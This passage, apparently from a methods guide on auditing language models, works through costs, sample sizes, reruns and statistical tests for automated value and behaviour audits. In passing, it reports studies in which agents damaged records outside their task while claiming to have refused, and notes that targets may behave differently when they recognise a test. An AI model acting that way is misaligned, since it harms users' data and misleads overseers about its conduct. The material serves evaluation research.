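| Target | 40-item questionnaire | 30-turn conversation, no caching | 30-turn conversation, caching |
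|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.012 | $0.63 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.025 | $1.26 | $0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.050 | $2.52 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.062 | $3.15 | $0.92 |

Caching doesn't make output cheaper, so on Opus 5.5 the replies now account for more than half of the target's cost. The number of tokens the target rereads still grows with the square of the number of turns, but each one costs a hundredth as much as an output token. Rereading would cost as much as the replies only in a conversation of about 100 turns.

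With Opus 5.5 in all three roles, the auditor adds $0.32 and the judge adds about $0.09 if it writes 1,000 tokens. The whole conversation then costs about $0.73, or 29 times as much as the questionnaire.

Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. A researcher can use this discount for the questionnaire, because no item depends on the answer to another, and for the judge, because its transcripts are already stored. The discount is impractical for the conversation, where each message depends on the one before, so the researcher would have to submit about 60 batches in sequence. With the discount on the questionnaire and the judge, the conversation costs about 55 times as much as the questionnaire.

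### What researchers have measured

Gautam and colleagues found that SimpleAudit used an average of 422,000 tokens per run. If a run is one pass through their eight scenarios, that is about 53,000 per conversation. The target accounted for 48% of the tokens, the auditor for 34% and the judge for 18%.

The target's share of the cost would be larger than its share of the tokens, because output costs more than input and the target produced most of the output. It produced 62,000 output tokens per run, compared with 8,000 for the auditor and 4,000 for the judge. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does for the models in the table, and there is no caching, the target accounts for about 63% of the cost.

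When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as auditor and judge instead of local models, token use rose about 1.8 times. They had turned reasoning off for the local models but left GPT-5 on its default settings, which probably explains part of the increase. The split between the roles stayed about the same, though, so the targets' token use must have risen too. An auditor that writes longer messages, or prompts longer replies, increases the number of tokens both sides use on every later turn.

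On the same scenarios, Petri used 717,000 tokens per run, 1.7 times as many as SimpleAudit. Its auditor took 65% of them, because it uses tools and repeatedly processes its own notes. But 368,000 of Petri's tokens were cached text that the auditor or judge processed again. A commercial provider would charge a tenth of the input price or less for those tokens, so the gap in dollars could be much smaller than the gap in tokens.

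The best dollar figures come from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They ran Petri with a limit of 30 turns and no rollback, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Leaving out the judge, an average audit cost:

- $0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target
- $0.93 with Claude Sonnet 4.6
- $1.44 with Claude Opus 4.8
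- $1.53 with GPT-5.5

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Sonnet 4.6 at $3 for input and $15 for output, while Sonnet 5.5 now costs $2 and $10. The same number of auditor tokens would cost a third less on the newer model.

At $0.83 to $1.53 each, one conversation from each of 170 seed instructions costs $141 to $260 per target, and ten runs of the full set would cost $1,400 to $2,600. Neither total includes a judge. Meridian Labs describes a full run of Petri's slightly larger library as "a non-trivial API spend".

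Judging a conversation can cost as much as the conversation itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both reasoning at length, score the transcripts from 7,284 audits. They estimate that this cost $9,000 to $17,000, or roughly $1.20 to $2.30 per audit for the two judges together.

They also found that a judge agreed better with human labels when it scored one dimension per request instead of the whole rubric. With Petri's 38 dimensions, the judge would read each transcript 38 times. In the 30-turn example, it would read 684,000 tokens, more than the target and the auditor combined. Caching makes this affordable if the transcript comes before the question about the dimension, because all 38 requests then begin with the same text.

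### The price of a more realistic conversation

A target that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by using more computation for each of the auditor's moves. In the version they used for their main comparison, the auditor drafts four candidate messages. A copy of the target criticises each one, the auditor rewrites it, and they repeat both steps once. Copies of the target then compare the candidates in pairs and choose the one that looks most like real use.

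One turn now takes 12 requests to the auditor, 8 for criticism, 11 for comparisons and 1 to the target, while an ordinary turn takes 1 to the auditor and 1 to the target. The estimated cost per audit rose to $19 to $34, which is 18 to 29 times the cost of an ordinary audit.

In the realism test, a copy of the target saw an audit transcript next to a real conversation and chose the more realistic one. Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time before the change and 26% after it. For Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 2% to 7%. After the change, the audits also followed their seed instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, so some no longer tested quite the same thing.

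The extra money could instead buy longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the limit to 235 turns and allowed rollback, which cost about as much. The worst branch of each long audit showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but was less realistic. A researcher who wants to find a failure may therefore prefer the long audit, while one who suspects that the target is behaving well because it is being tested has a reason to pay for realism.

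The researchers paid more than the estimates, $30 to $79 per audit, partly because of a caching mistake. Each comparison request contained the conversation so far followed by two candidates, and the software stored all of it as one block. The next request had different candidates, so it couldn't reuse the block. They paid the extra 25% for storage on nearly every comparison and saved almost nothing by it. Storing only the shared conversation would have fixed this.

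The slow turns also meant that the target's cached history often expired before it was needed again, because Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes and many requests came between two of the target's replies. Writing to a one-hour cache costs twice the input price, compared with 1.25 times for the five-minute cache. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI keeps cached text for 30 minutes by default and charges 1.25 times the input price to write it.

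### Costs that aren't tokens

Anthropic describes auditing a model by hand as building an environment, running the model, reading the transcripts and combining the results. Petri automates these steps, but people still have to revise the scenarios.

Even ready-made scenarios take work to check. Ahlqvist and colleagues reviewed Petri's 181 seed instructions and excluded 32, including some that needed several branches and four that occasionally made the auditor or judge refuse. Gautam and colleagues want experts in the local rules to review a set of scenarios before an organisation relies on it. They also recommend running the set, reading the worst failures, revising it and running it again. Every revision creates a new instrument, so each round means paying to run all the targets again.

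Reading transcripts is slow. The 18,000 tokens of the example are about 13,500 words by Anthropic's rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, and take 54 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At $50 an hour, one careful reading costs $45, about 60 times as much as the conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose a judge. If each were as long as the example, reading them once would take more than 58 hours.

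Some conversations produce no usable score. The auditor may lose track of the conversation, a judge may refuse to score harmful material, or a request may fail. Meridian Labs recommends dropping or rerunning these failed audits. If a share f of conversations fails and the researcher replaces them, each usable one costs c/(1 − f), where c is the cost of one attempt. A failure rate of 10% would raise the cost from $0.73 to $0.81.

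The larger risk is that failures aren't random. If a judge refuses to score the most harmful transcripts, dropping them makes the target look safer than it is. When a judge refused a scenario under one method, Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped it for that judge under every method they were comparing. This keeps the comparison fair but can't recover the missing cases. Providers may also block an account that sends too many harmful requests, which can stop a study.

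Time can be a tighter limit than money. A 30-turn conversation needs 60 requests in sequence, which takes ten minutes at ten seconds each, while a researcher can send all 40 questionnaire items at once. Conversations can run in parallel, but providers limit how many requests an account may send, and exceeding the limit causes retries that slow the run. Meridian Labs estimates that a full run of Petri's library typically takes a few hours.

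UK AISI, the British government institute whose software Petri runs on, lists automatic retries, recovery from crashes, and limits on time, tokens and cost in *Running Evals*. A cost limit on each conversation cuts off the longest ones first, and those may be the ones in which the target gives way only after many turns. A limit on the whole study avoids this problem.

Lowering the turn limit is the simplest way to save money. Going from 30 turns to 15 cuts the target's input from 270,000 tokens to 67,500. A lower limit also changes what the score means, since targets in Nogueira and colleagues' conversations sided with an insistent user far more often after five turns than after one. Petri can instead shorten the auditor's history as it grows, which saves tokens but loses some detail from earlier turns.

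### Cost per unit of precision

If each independent observation costs c, reaching a given standard error costs:

total cost = c × variance / (standard error)²

Halving the standard error takes four times as many observations, so it costs four times as much. If the price per observation rises, the cost of any given gain in precision rises by the same factor.

The five invented scores for Tom's scenario had a variance of 5.5. At that variance, a standard error of 0.5 takes 22 observations and one of 0.25 takes 88:

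| Observation | Cost of one | Standard error 0.5 | Standard error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, Opus 5.5 | $0.025 | $0.55 | $2.18 |
| Conversation, Opus 5.5 in all roles | $0.73 | $16 | $64 |
| Conversation with added realism, Sonnet 4.6, no judge | $19.20 | $422 | $1,690 |

The first row assumes that questionnaire scores vary as much as conversation scores, which favors the conversations. Questionnaire scores usually vary much less between runs, so the difference in cost for the same precision is larger than the difference in price. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. How to divide a budget between new scenarios and reruns depends on how similar the reruns are and how long it takes to write and check a scenario.

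A change to the instrument that doubles the cost of a conversation improves precision for a given budget only if it more than halves the variance. Added realism made the Sonnet 4.6 audits 21 times as expensive, so by this standard it would have to reduce a variance of 5.5 to below 0.27. It may still be worth paying for because it may reduce bias, which running more of the cheaper conversations would not do.

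Human reading affects the cost most. If somebody reads every transcript, each conversation costs about $46 instead of $0.73, and reaching a standard error of 0.25 costs about $4,000 instead of $64. Reading a random sample of transcripts is usually enough to check how well the judge is scoring, and the worst-scoring ones are worth reading separately.

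## How many scenarios and reruns a claim needs

A researcher with a fixed budget can spend it on new scenarios or on more reruns of existing ones, and the right split depends on the claim. "This model misleads absent third parties in about 20% of such requests" is a claim about a rate. "Model A does so less often than model B" and "the new version does so less often than the old one" are claims about a difference, which is often smaller between versions. "This model never forges a document" is a claim about whether a behaviour ever occurs. A set of conversations can be large enough to support one of these claims and far too small to support another.

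The simplest claim is an estimate of a single rate. If the true rate is 20% and each conversation uses a different scenario, 246 conversations give a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points either way, and 62 give one of about 10 points either way.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and reruns

Suppose a researcher runs N scenarios R times each. Let B be the variance between the scenarios' long-run averages, and W the average variance between reruns of the same scenario. The variance of the overall mean is:

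variance = (B + W/R) / N

A new scenario reduces both parts, because N divides both, while another rerun reduces only the second. With the invented values from the ICC example (B = 6 and W = 2), 400 conversations give a standard error of 0.14 for 400 scenarios run once, 0.25 for 100 scenarios run four times, and 0.78 for 10 scenarios run 40 times. If scenarios cost nothing, one run of each is best whatever the ICC.

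Scenarios do cost something, because somebody has to write and check them. If a scenario costs s and a conversation costs c, the study costs N(s + Rc). Multiplying the variance by the cost gives:

(B + W/R)(s + Rc) = Bs + Wc + BcR + Ws/R

N has dropped out, so the best R is the same for every budget. Only the last two terms depend on R. One rises with R and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives:

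R = √((W/B) × (s/c))

Say a scenario takes 12 minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour, or $10, and a conversation costs $0.73, as in the example with Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles. The best R is √((2/6) × (10/0.73)), or 2.1. With $500 to spend, the options look like this:

| Reruns per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.42 |
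| 10 | 28 | 0.47 |

At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.75, anything from one to five reruns per scenario is nearly as good as the best number of reruns. At an ICC of 0.1, the best number would be about 11.

### When the scenarios are the whole population

B belongs in the formula only if the scenarios are meant to represent others like them. If a developer has 20 scenarios that every release must pass and makes claims only about those 20, the variance is W/(NR), and the rest of the budget should go on reruns.

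When the scenarios are fixed, the overall average is most precise if each scenario's number of reruns is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so a scenario in which the target nearly always refuses needs few reruns. In a middle case, a researcher draws 85 scenarios at random from a library of 170 and makes a claim about the library. The part of the variance that comes from B is then half as large as it would be for a claim about all similar scenarios.

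Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

### What reruns have bought in practice

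The measurements in this part come from tests of task performance, so the numbers don't transfer directly to values, although the methods do.

If B is the variance between problems, W the variance between reruns of the same problem, and N the number of problems, unlimited reruns would cut the variance of the average score from (B + W)/N to B/N. That is a reduction by a factor of 1 + W/B, or 1/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34. For the median model, no number of reruns could narrow the confidence interval by more than 14%, and for the most variable model the limit was 23%. Doubling the number of problems narrows it by 29%. Reruns helped so little because models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average out. The temperature was also only 0.3. Long conversations have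 more room to diverge, so the limit for an interactive probe may well be higher.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions call for reasoning and tools such as web search, the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials on easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

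Much of that settling is avoidable, because they estimate B from the variance of the question averages without subtracting the part due to chance, W/R. If the true ICC is 0.774, this gives 0.797 on average from two trials, which is the figure they report for GPT-5 on the easiest questions. Zhou and colleagues did subtract it. Their estimates from two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, and using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08.

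A third study asked how many runs it takes to rank things. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent attempted four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, with five runs of each. Reliability here is the ranking coefficient from generalizability theory, applied to configurations instead of targets:

reliability with n runs = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

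A reliability of 0.8, a common standard, requires n = 4(1 − ICC)/ICC runs per configuration. The pooled ICC was 39%, so the agent needed 6.2 runs per configuration. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, the ICC was 46% and the number fell to 4.7. For single tasks, it ranged from 4.1 to 54. The 54 came from a task where almost every run used the same weak specialist model, so the configurations hardly differed.

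The same formula applies to scenarios if the researcher wants to know which ones lead the model to deceive. Two reruns are enough at an ICC of 0.75, but an ICC of 0.3 requires ten. Someone who only wants the average over all scenarios doesn't need a reliable score for each one.

### Conversations needed to tell two models apart

For two elicitation rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent conversations per model is:

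n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for a false alarm and the 0.84 from 80% power. The last column gives the cost of both models' conversations at $0.73 each.

| True rates | Conversations per model | Cost for both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 | $120 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 | $430 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 | $1,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | $3,400 |
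| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,054 | $5,900 |

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the last pair of rates as an example because studies of fine-tuned models often report misalignment rates below 1%. Some of those studies collect thousands of replies to a handful of questions. Kaplan points out that a well-known evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent units.

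"Independent" in the table means one conversation per scenario. With three reruns per scenario and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the number of conversations needed doubles from 686 to 1,372, which requires 458 scenarios.

### Running both models on the same scenarios

If both targets face the same scenarios, the researcher can subtract one score from the other within each scenario and analyse the differences. Whatever makes the reference letter a harder test than the used car for both targets then cancels. Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios, which for equal reruns is:

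N = 7.85 × (D + W_A/R + W_B/R) / δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values. Here δ is the difference to detect, and D is the variance, across scenarios, of the true difference between the targets. If both targets have the same B and their scenario averages have a correlation of r, then D = 2B(1 − r).

With B = 6 and W = 2, detecting a difference of one point takes 126 separate scenarios for each target. If the targets share scenarios and r is 0.8, then D is 2.4 and 51 scenarios are enough, with one conversation per target in each scenario.

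Pairing also reduces the number of scenarios needed to compare elicitation rates. Suppose the true rates are 10% for target A and 15% for target B. Both mislead the third party in 8% of scenarios, only A does in 2%, and only B does in 7%. Detecting the difference then takes about 280 shared scenarios, compared with 686 separate ones per target.

Pairing can't cancel chance differences between conversations, so with B = 1 and W = 7, a correlation of 0.8 lowers the number needed only from 126 to 114. Pairing also doesn't help if the targets fail in unrelated scenarios, and it increases the number needed if one tends to fail where the other holds firm.

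*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. Pairing the models' results question by question typically halved the variance of the difference between their scores. Most of the remaining variance came from chance variation between answers to the same question, so averaging over reruns could reduce it further. On a set of 164 coding problems, a difference had to reach 11 points to count as significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

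This is consistent with the ceiling of 14%, which Zhou and colleagues calculated for one model's score. That score contains all of B, whereas a paired difference contains only D. At their median ratio of W to B, 0.34, chance variation becomes the larger part of a paired difference once r exceeds 0.66. For a paired comparison, D therefore replaces B in the formula for the best R. In the example with $10 scenarios, this raises R from 2.1 to 3.4.

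### Small changes between versions

Of these studies, Kaplan's experiments come closest to measuring values. Kaplan used single questions, not conversations, to test such things as whether a model would accept more access or resources than its task needs. Each of the 30 questions had six wordings, and a model sorted the replies. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and looked for changes in the answers.

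The smallest change the 30 questions could detect depended on how often the model already gave the desired answer. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on gave it about 95% of the time, and the questions could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave it about 85% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 63% of the time. Answers in these two cases varied more, so the smallest detectable changes were about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point change in these cases would take 50 to 140 questions.

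A claim that nothing has changed needs its own calculation, because a small study will usually find no significant difference even if there is one. Kaplan reports the range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the change. Qwen fine-tuned on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained only on correct advice, which is informative. For Llama trained on correct advice, 30 questions weren't enough to rule out a change of 5 points from the original model. If two models both have true rates of 10%, an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other requires about 617 independent conversations per model.

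The bound also applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning switched off, the same 75% version of Qwen gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than its comparison model.

### Behaviours that appear only sometimes

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, studied agents that could change records in simulated company databases. A program compared each database before and after the run to check whether the agent had done damage outside its task. The study measured damage rather than values, so its rates don't apply to value probes, but the same arithmetic can be used to work out how many scenarios and reruns a claim needs.

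No model did damage on every run of any task. On a task that required a board's approval before a change, Claude Opus 4.6 went wrong in 5 of 32 runs (16%). At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Across 13 model-task pairs that showed damage during development, a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. For five pairs from models held back for the main test, the figure was 57.5%.

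Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so these figures don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work. The 80% is probably too low even for the tasks in the study, because it covers only pairs that showed damage within eight runs. A pair with a true damage rate of 5% would show none in eight runs about two times out of three.

Whether to rerun a scenario or use new ones depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to claim that the target won't write Tom's misleading letter has to rerun Tom's scenario. New scenarios are better for finding out whether the target misleads anybody. Suppose 5% of scenarios can bring out the behaviour, each in 16% of runs. Running 180 scenarios once each has a 76% chance of finding it at least once. Running 10 scenarios 18 times each has only a 39% chance, because the ten may include none that can bring it out.

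### Testing many values at once

A judge that scores 38 dimensions gives the researcher 38 chances to find a difference. If two targets were identical and the dimensions independent, a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false alarms on average, and there would be at least one 86% of the time. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model 40 times, and two of the 40 intervals for one group of questions excluded zero.

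The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 38 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0013. Telling 10% from 15% with 80% power then takes about 1,440 conversations per model instead of 686. With ten tests, one for each of Schwartz's values, it takes about 1,160. The judge can score every dimension from the same conversations, but if each value needs its own scenarios, the study needs ten times that number.

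Dimensions such as deception and manipulation tend to rise together, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. A common alternative for exploratory work is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The researcher sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than 0.05 × k/38, and reports those k differences. Naming one value in advance as the main test and treating the other 37 as leads for later studies needs even less data. Comparing models also adds tests, since 16 models make 120 pairs.

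### Stopping early

Checking the results along the way and stopping once the difference is significant can save money on conversations, but it raises the false-alarm rate. With an ordinary test, five evenly spaced checks raise the rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

Some tests allow a check after every conversation. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains one kind, the e-process, which works like a gambler's stake. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis of no difference before seeing each result:

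new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(X − μ₀))

X is the result, μ₀ is its average if there is no difference, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If there is no difference, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop and claim a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

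Suppose the researcher predicts that target B misleads more often than target A, and counts only the shared scenarios in which exactly one of them misled. If there were no difference, B would be the one that misled in about half of these. At λ = 0.8, the stake is multiplied by 1.4 each time B misled and by 0.6 each time A did. If B misled in 12 of the first 14 such scenarios, the stake is 1.4¹² × 0.6², or 20.4, and the study can end. When the difference is small, this kind of test usually needs more data than one with a fixed sample size.

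Testing can also stop once the interval is narrow enough, whatever the result. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this with Bayesian intervals and warns that the method depends on a random order of items. Choosing items adaptively can invalidate it, as can a change in the model during the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to allow an auditor to choose each test based on earlier results. Such an audit can support a claim that a failure exists, but not a claim about its average rate over ordinary scenarios.

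### A pilot, then a preregistered study

A small pilot can supply the values of B, W and D used in the formulas. The pilot needs at least two reruns per scenario, because the researcher can't separate W from B with only one run.

The difference found in a pilot is a poor guide to how many questions the main study needs. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven dimensions and showed a drop of about 18 points on the self-interest dimension. Kaplan had picked that dimension partly for its large effect, so the main experiment used new questions, and the drop was 12 points. A study with just enough questions to detect 18 points with 80% power would have had only a 46% chance of detecting 12. The calculation of how many questions to use should start from the smallest difference that would matter to the reader.

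Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the main data. For an interactive probe, the plan should specify the main value and its threshold, the scenarios, the numbers N and R, the auditor, the judge, how to handle failed conversations, the stopping rule and the test.

Khurdi's favourite early finding was that agents do damage while declaring that they have refused. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 12 of 16 runs. Khurdi's study plan listed in advance what would count against the finding, and the two new models held out for the check mostly did their damage openly, so Khurdi withdrew the general claim. The plan also required at least eight damaging pairs to confirm the miss rate, but the held-out models produced five. Adding weaker models would have supplied the rest, but Khurdi declined and called the result underpowered.

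Even this plan did not specify the weights for its "pooled" miss rate, which had to be above 0.5. Counting each pair equally gave 0.575, but weighting by the number of damaging runs gave 0.494, below the threshold. A plan for conversations should likewise state whether each scenario or each conversation counts equally, which matters as soon as some conversations fail.

### A complete design for $3,000

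Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model misleads absent third parties more or less often than the old one. The main result is the elicitation rate, with a threshold of 7. A model drafts the scenarios, and a person spends six minutes checking each one, at $5 per scenario. A conversation costs $0.73, and a second judge adds $0.09. One attempt in ten fails, so each usable conversation costs $0.91.

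The pilot has 20 scenarios and costs $246. Both versions go through each scenario four times, twice with each of two auditors. Suppose the pilot shows an average rate of about 25%, with B = 0.09, W = 0.10 and a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' scenario averages. D is then 2 × 0.09 × 0.3, or 0.054, and the best R is √((0.10/0.054) × (5/0.91)), or 3.2. The developer keeps R at 4, as in the pilot, which loses almost no precision and gives each auditor two runs of each scenario per version.

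| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot, 20 scenarios | $246 |
| Main study, 180 new scenarios, 1,440 conversations | $2,210 |
| A person reads 12 randomly chosen transcripts | $540 |
| Total | $2,996 |

The developer then publishes the plan and runs the main study without checking the results before it ends. For each scenario, the developer averages each version's four scores and subtracts one average from the other, then calculates the standard error from the 180 differences. The smallest change the study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × √((0.054 + 0.20/4)/180), or 6.7 percentage points. For the same money, the smallest detectable change would have been 7.8 points with either one run of 324 scenarios or ten runs of 95.

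The study would probably detect a fall from 25% to 18%, but it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall to 22%. Twenty pilot scenarios also give only a rough estimate of D. If the true value were twice the estimate, the smallest detectable change would be 8.3 points.

If the new version never forges a document in its 720 conversations, the upper limit on the forgery rate is between 0.4% and 1.7%, depending on how similar the reruns are. The two auditors provide only a weak check on the main result, because even in the best case the study would reliably detect a disagreement between them only if their estimates of the change differed by more than about 9 points.

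## Designs that combine questionnaires and conversations

The $3,000 design uses only conversations, although a 40-item questionnaire costs about a thirtieth as much as one conversation. Researchers can combine the two methods by asking questionnaire items partway through a conversation, using questionnaire answers to choose which conversations to run, or using those answers to correct the average conversation score for a sample of scenarios that is unrepresentative by chance.

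### Fixed questions on a copy of the conversation

Suppose the office manager has just asked for the letter a second time. The researcher's program copies the conversation so far, adds the reference-letter item to the copy as the next user message, records the rating and deletes the copy. The original conversation continues unaffected. Repeating this at set points gives a series of ratings for an identically worded item, while the conversation itself can go in any direction.

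The copy is needed because a model may act in line with its earlier answers, as Kocielnik and colleagues' results on sycophancy suggest.

Prompt caching keeps the extra cost low. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) adds yes-or-no questions to copies of a conversation to track how persuasion changes a model's answers. With caching, the server processes only the new question. In the earlier 30-turn example with Claude Opus 5.5, asking 40 items at the end would cost about $0.17 with caching and $2.90 without. With caching, asking them at five evenly spaced points would cost $0.56, and asking them after every turn would cost about $3, four times as much as the conversation itself.

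Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this design in *Stick to your Role!*, using 21 models that are now old. Each model chatted about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a copy of itself that played a user. They then gave the model the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, asking each item separately after the same chat. They correlated each model's ranking of the questionnaire's ten values after one topic with its ranking after another. The average correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.17 for LLaMA-2-70B. Longer chats didn't lower the correlation for the most stable models.

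The result was different when Mixtral played 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Kovač and colleagues checked whether a character who valued tradition more than another after one chat still did so after a chat on a different topic. The correlation between the characters' orderings in the two chats fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43. Each character's own ranking of values stayed fairly stable, so the characters must have drifted towards a shared profile, which would not have been visible from looking at one character at a time.

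A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that the topic had an effect, because answers also vary by chance. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' confidence, estimates the ordinary variation between repeats in a control condition and counts only the excess as drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivation at preset turns and compares the answers with a baseline from before the conversation, but a single baseline answer doesn't show how much answers vary by chance.

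In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used copies of much longer conversations to question models partway through. Volunteers donated 57 real sessions, most of them coding work. At set points, the researchers copied each session, told the model to put the coding aside and asked a fixed question, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner, which often means disclaiming preferences. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length, to separate the effect of content from that of length.

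In one session tested on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The drop usually appeared at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Unrelated or shuffled sessions produced a similar drop, so this session's history probably wasn't the cause. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge put the average drop at 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even on whether scores fell or rose. They agreed better on which models drifted more. Open-ended questions make the result depend on the judge again, a problem that numerical ratings avoid.

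### What the embedded answers measure

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions at each turn of a conversation without changing the conversation. In one task, a simulated user described a personal conflict piece by piece, and after each piece the researchers asked seven open-weight models whether the user was at fault. They took the answer from the token probabilities and repeated each question with the options rotated, so every option appeared once in every position. If a model adds a fixed amount of probability to each position, these amounts must add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so averaging over the rotations cancels them. With five options, this takes five requests, while using every possible order would take 120.

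The models blamed the user less when they took part in the conversation than when they received the same facts with only neutral acknowledgements in between. The effect was strongest early on. It made the models less accurate in conflicts where the user was at fault, although only 14 of the 100 conflicts were like this.

The user's style made no clear difference to the final verdict, but it did change the replies. When users blamed themselves, the models pushed back on deserved blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for other styles. A researcher who looked only at the embedded answers would have missed this, so the judge still has to read the conversation.

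Asking a question can also change what the researcher is trying to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared these ratings with linear probes' estimates of the same four states, based on the model's internal activations.

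The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Over ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, but the linear probe readings for them fell. Where ratings and probe readings had a significant positive relationship, the reading from the reply before the question explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, while a reading taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. Asking the question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply.

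Asking a question in a copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the rest of the original, but the question can still affect its own answer. If the target is asked about honesty halfway through the conversation about Tom, its rating may mostly reflect how it responds to direct questions about honesty.

Artificially changing the activations moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But Martorell and Bianchi studied feelings, not values, and only in small models. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, which probably explains part of the closer match.

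### A hundred items in one conversation

Some researchers ask all the items of a questionnaire one after another in a single conversation. The probability of a set of answers is then:

P(answers) = P(a₁ | q₁) × P(a₂ | q₁, a₁, q₂) × P(a₃ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, q₃) × …

Each answer now depends on all the earlier ones, even though the questionnaire's wording never changes. If the model happens to rate the first item about lying 4 instead of 2, it may rate later ones higher to stay consistent.

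When the chance errors in different answers are positively correlated, the average is less precise because the errors don't cancel as well. If the errors in any two of 100 answers have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what it would be for independent answers, and the standard error is about 2.4 times as large.

The order of the items can also affect the results. *CAPE* (2025) compared random order with two ways of arranging items by personality trait. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted markedly, especially when all the items about one trait were grouped together. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) found no significant effect of order for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose average scores moved by at most 0.17 points on a five-point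 scale. All these models are old, so a researcher would have to test a current one for order effects.

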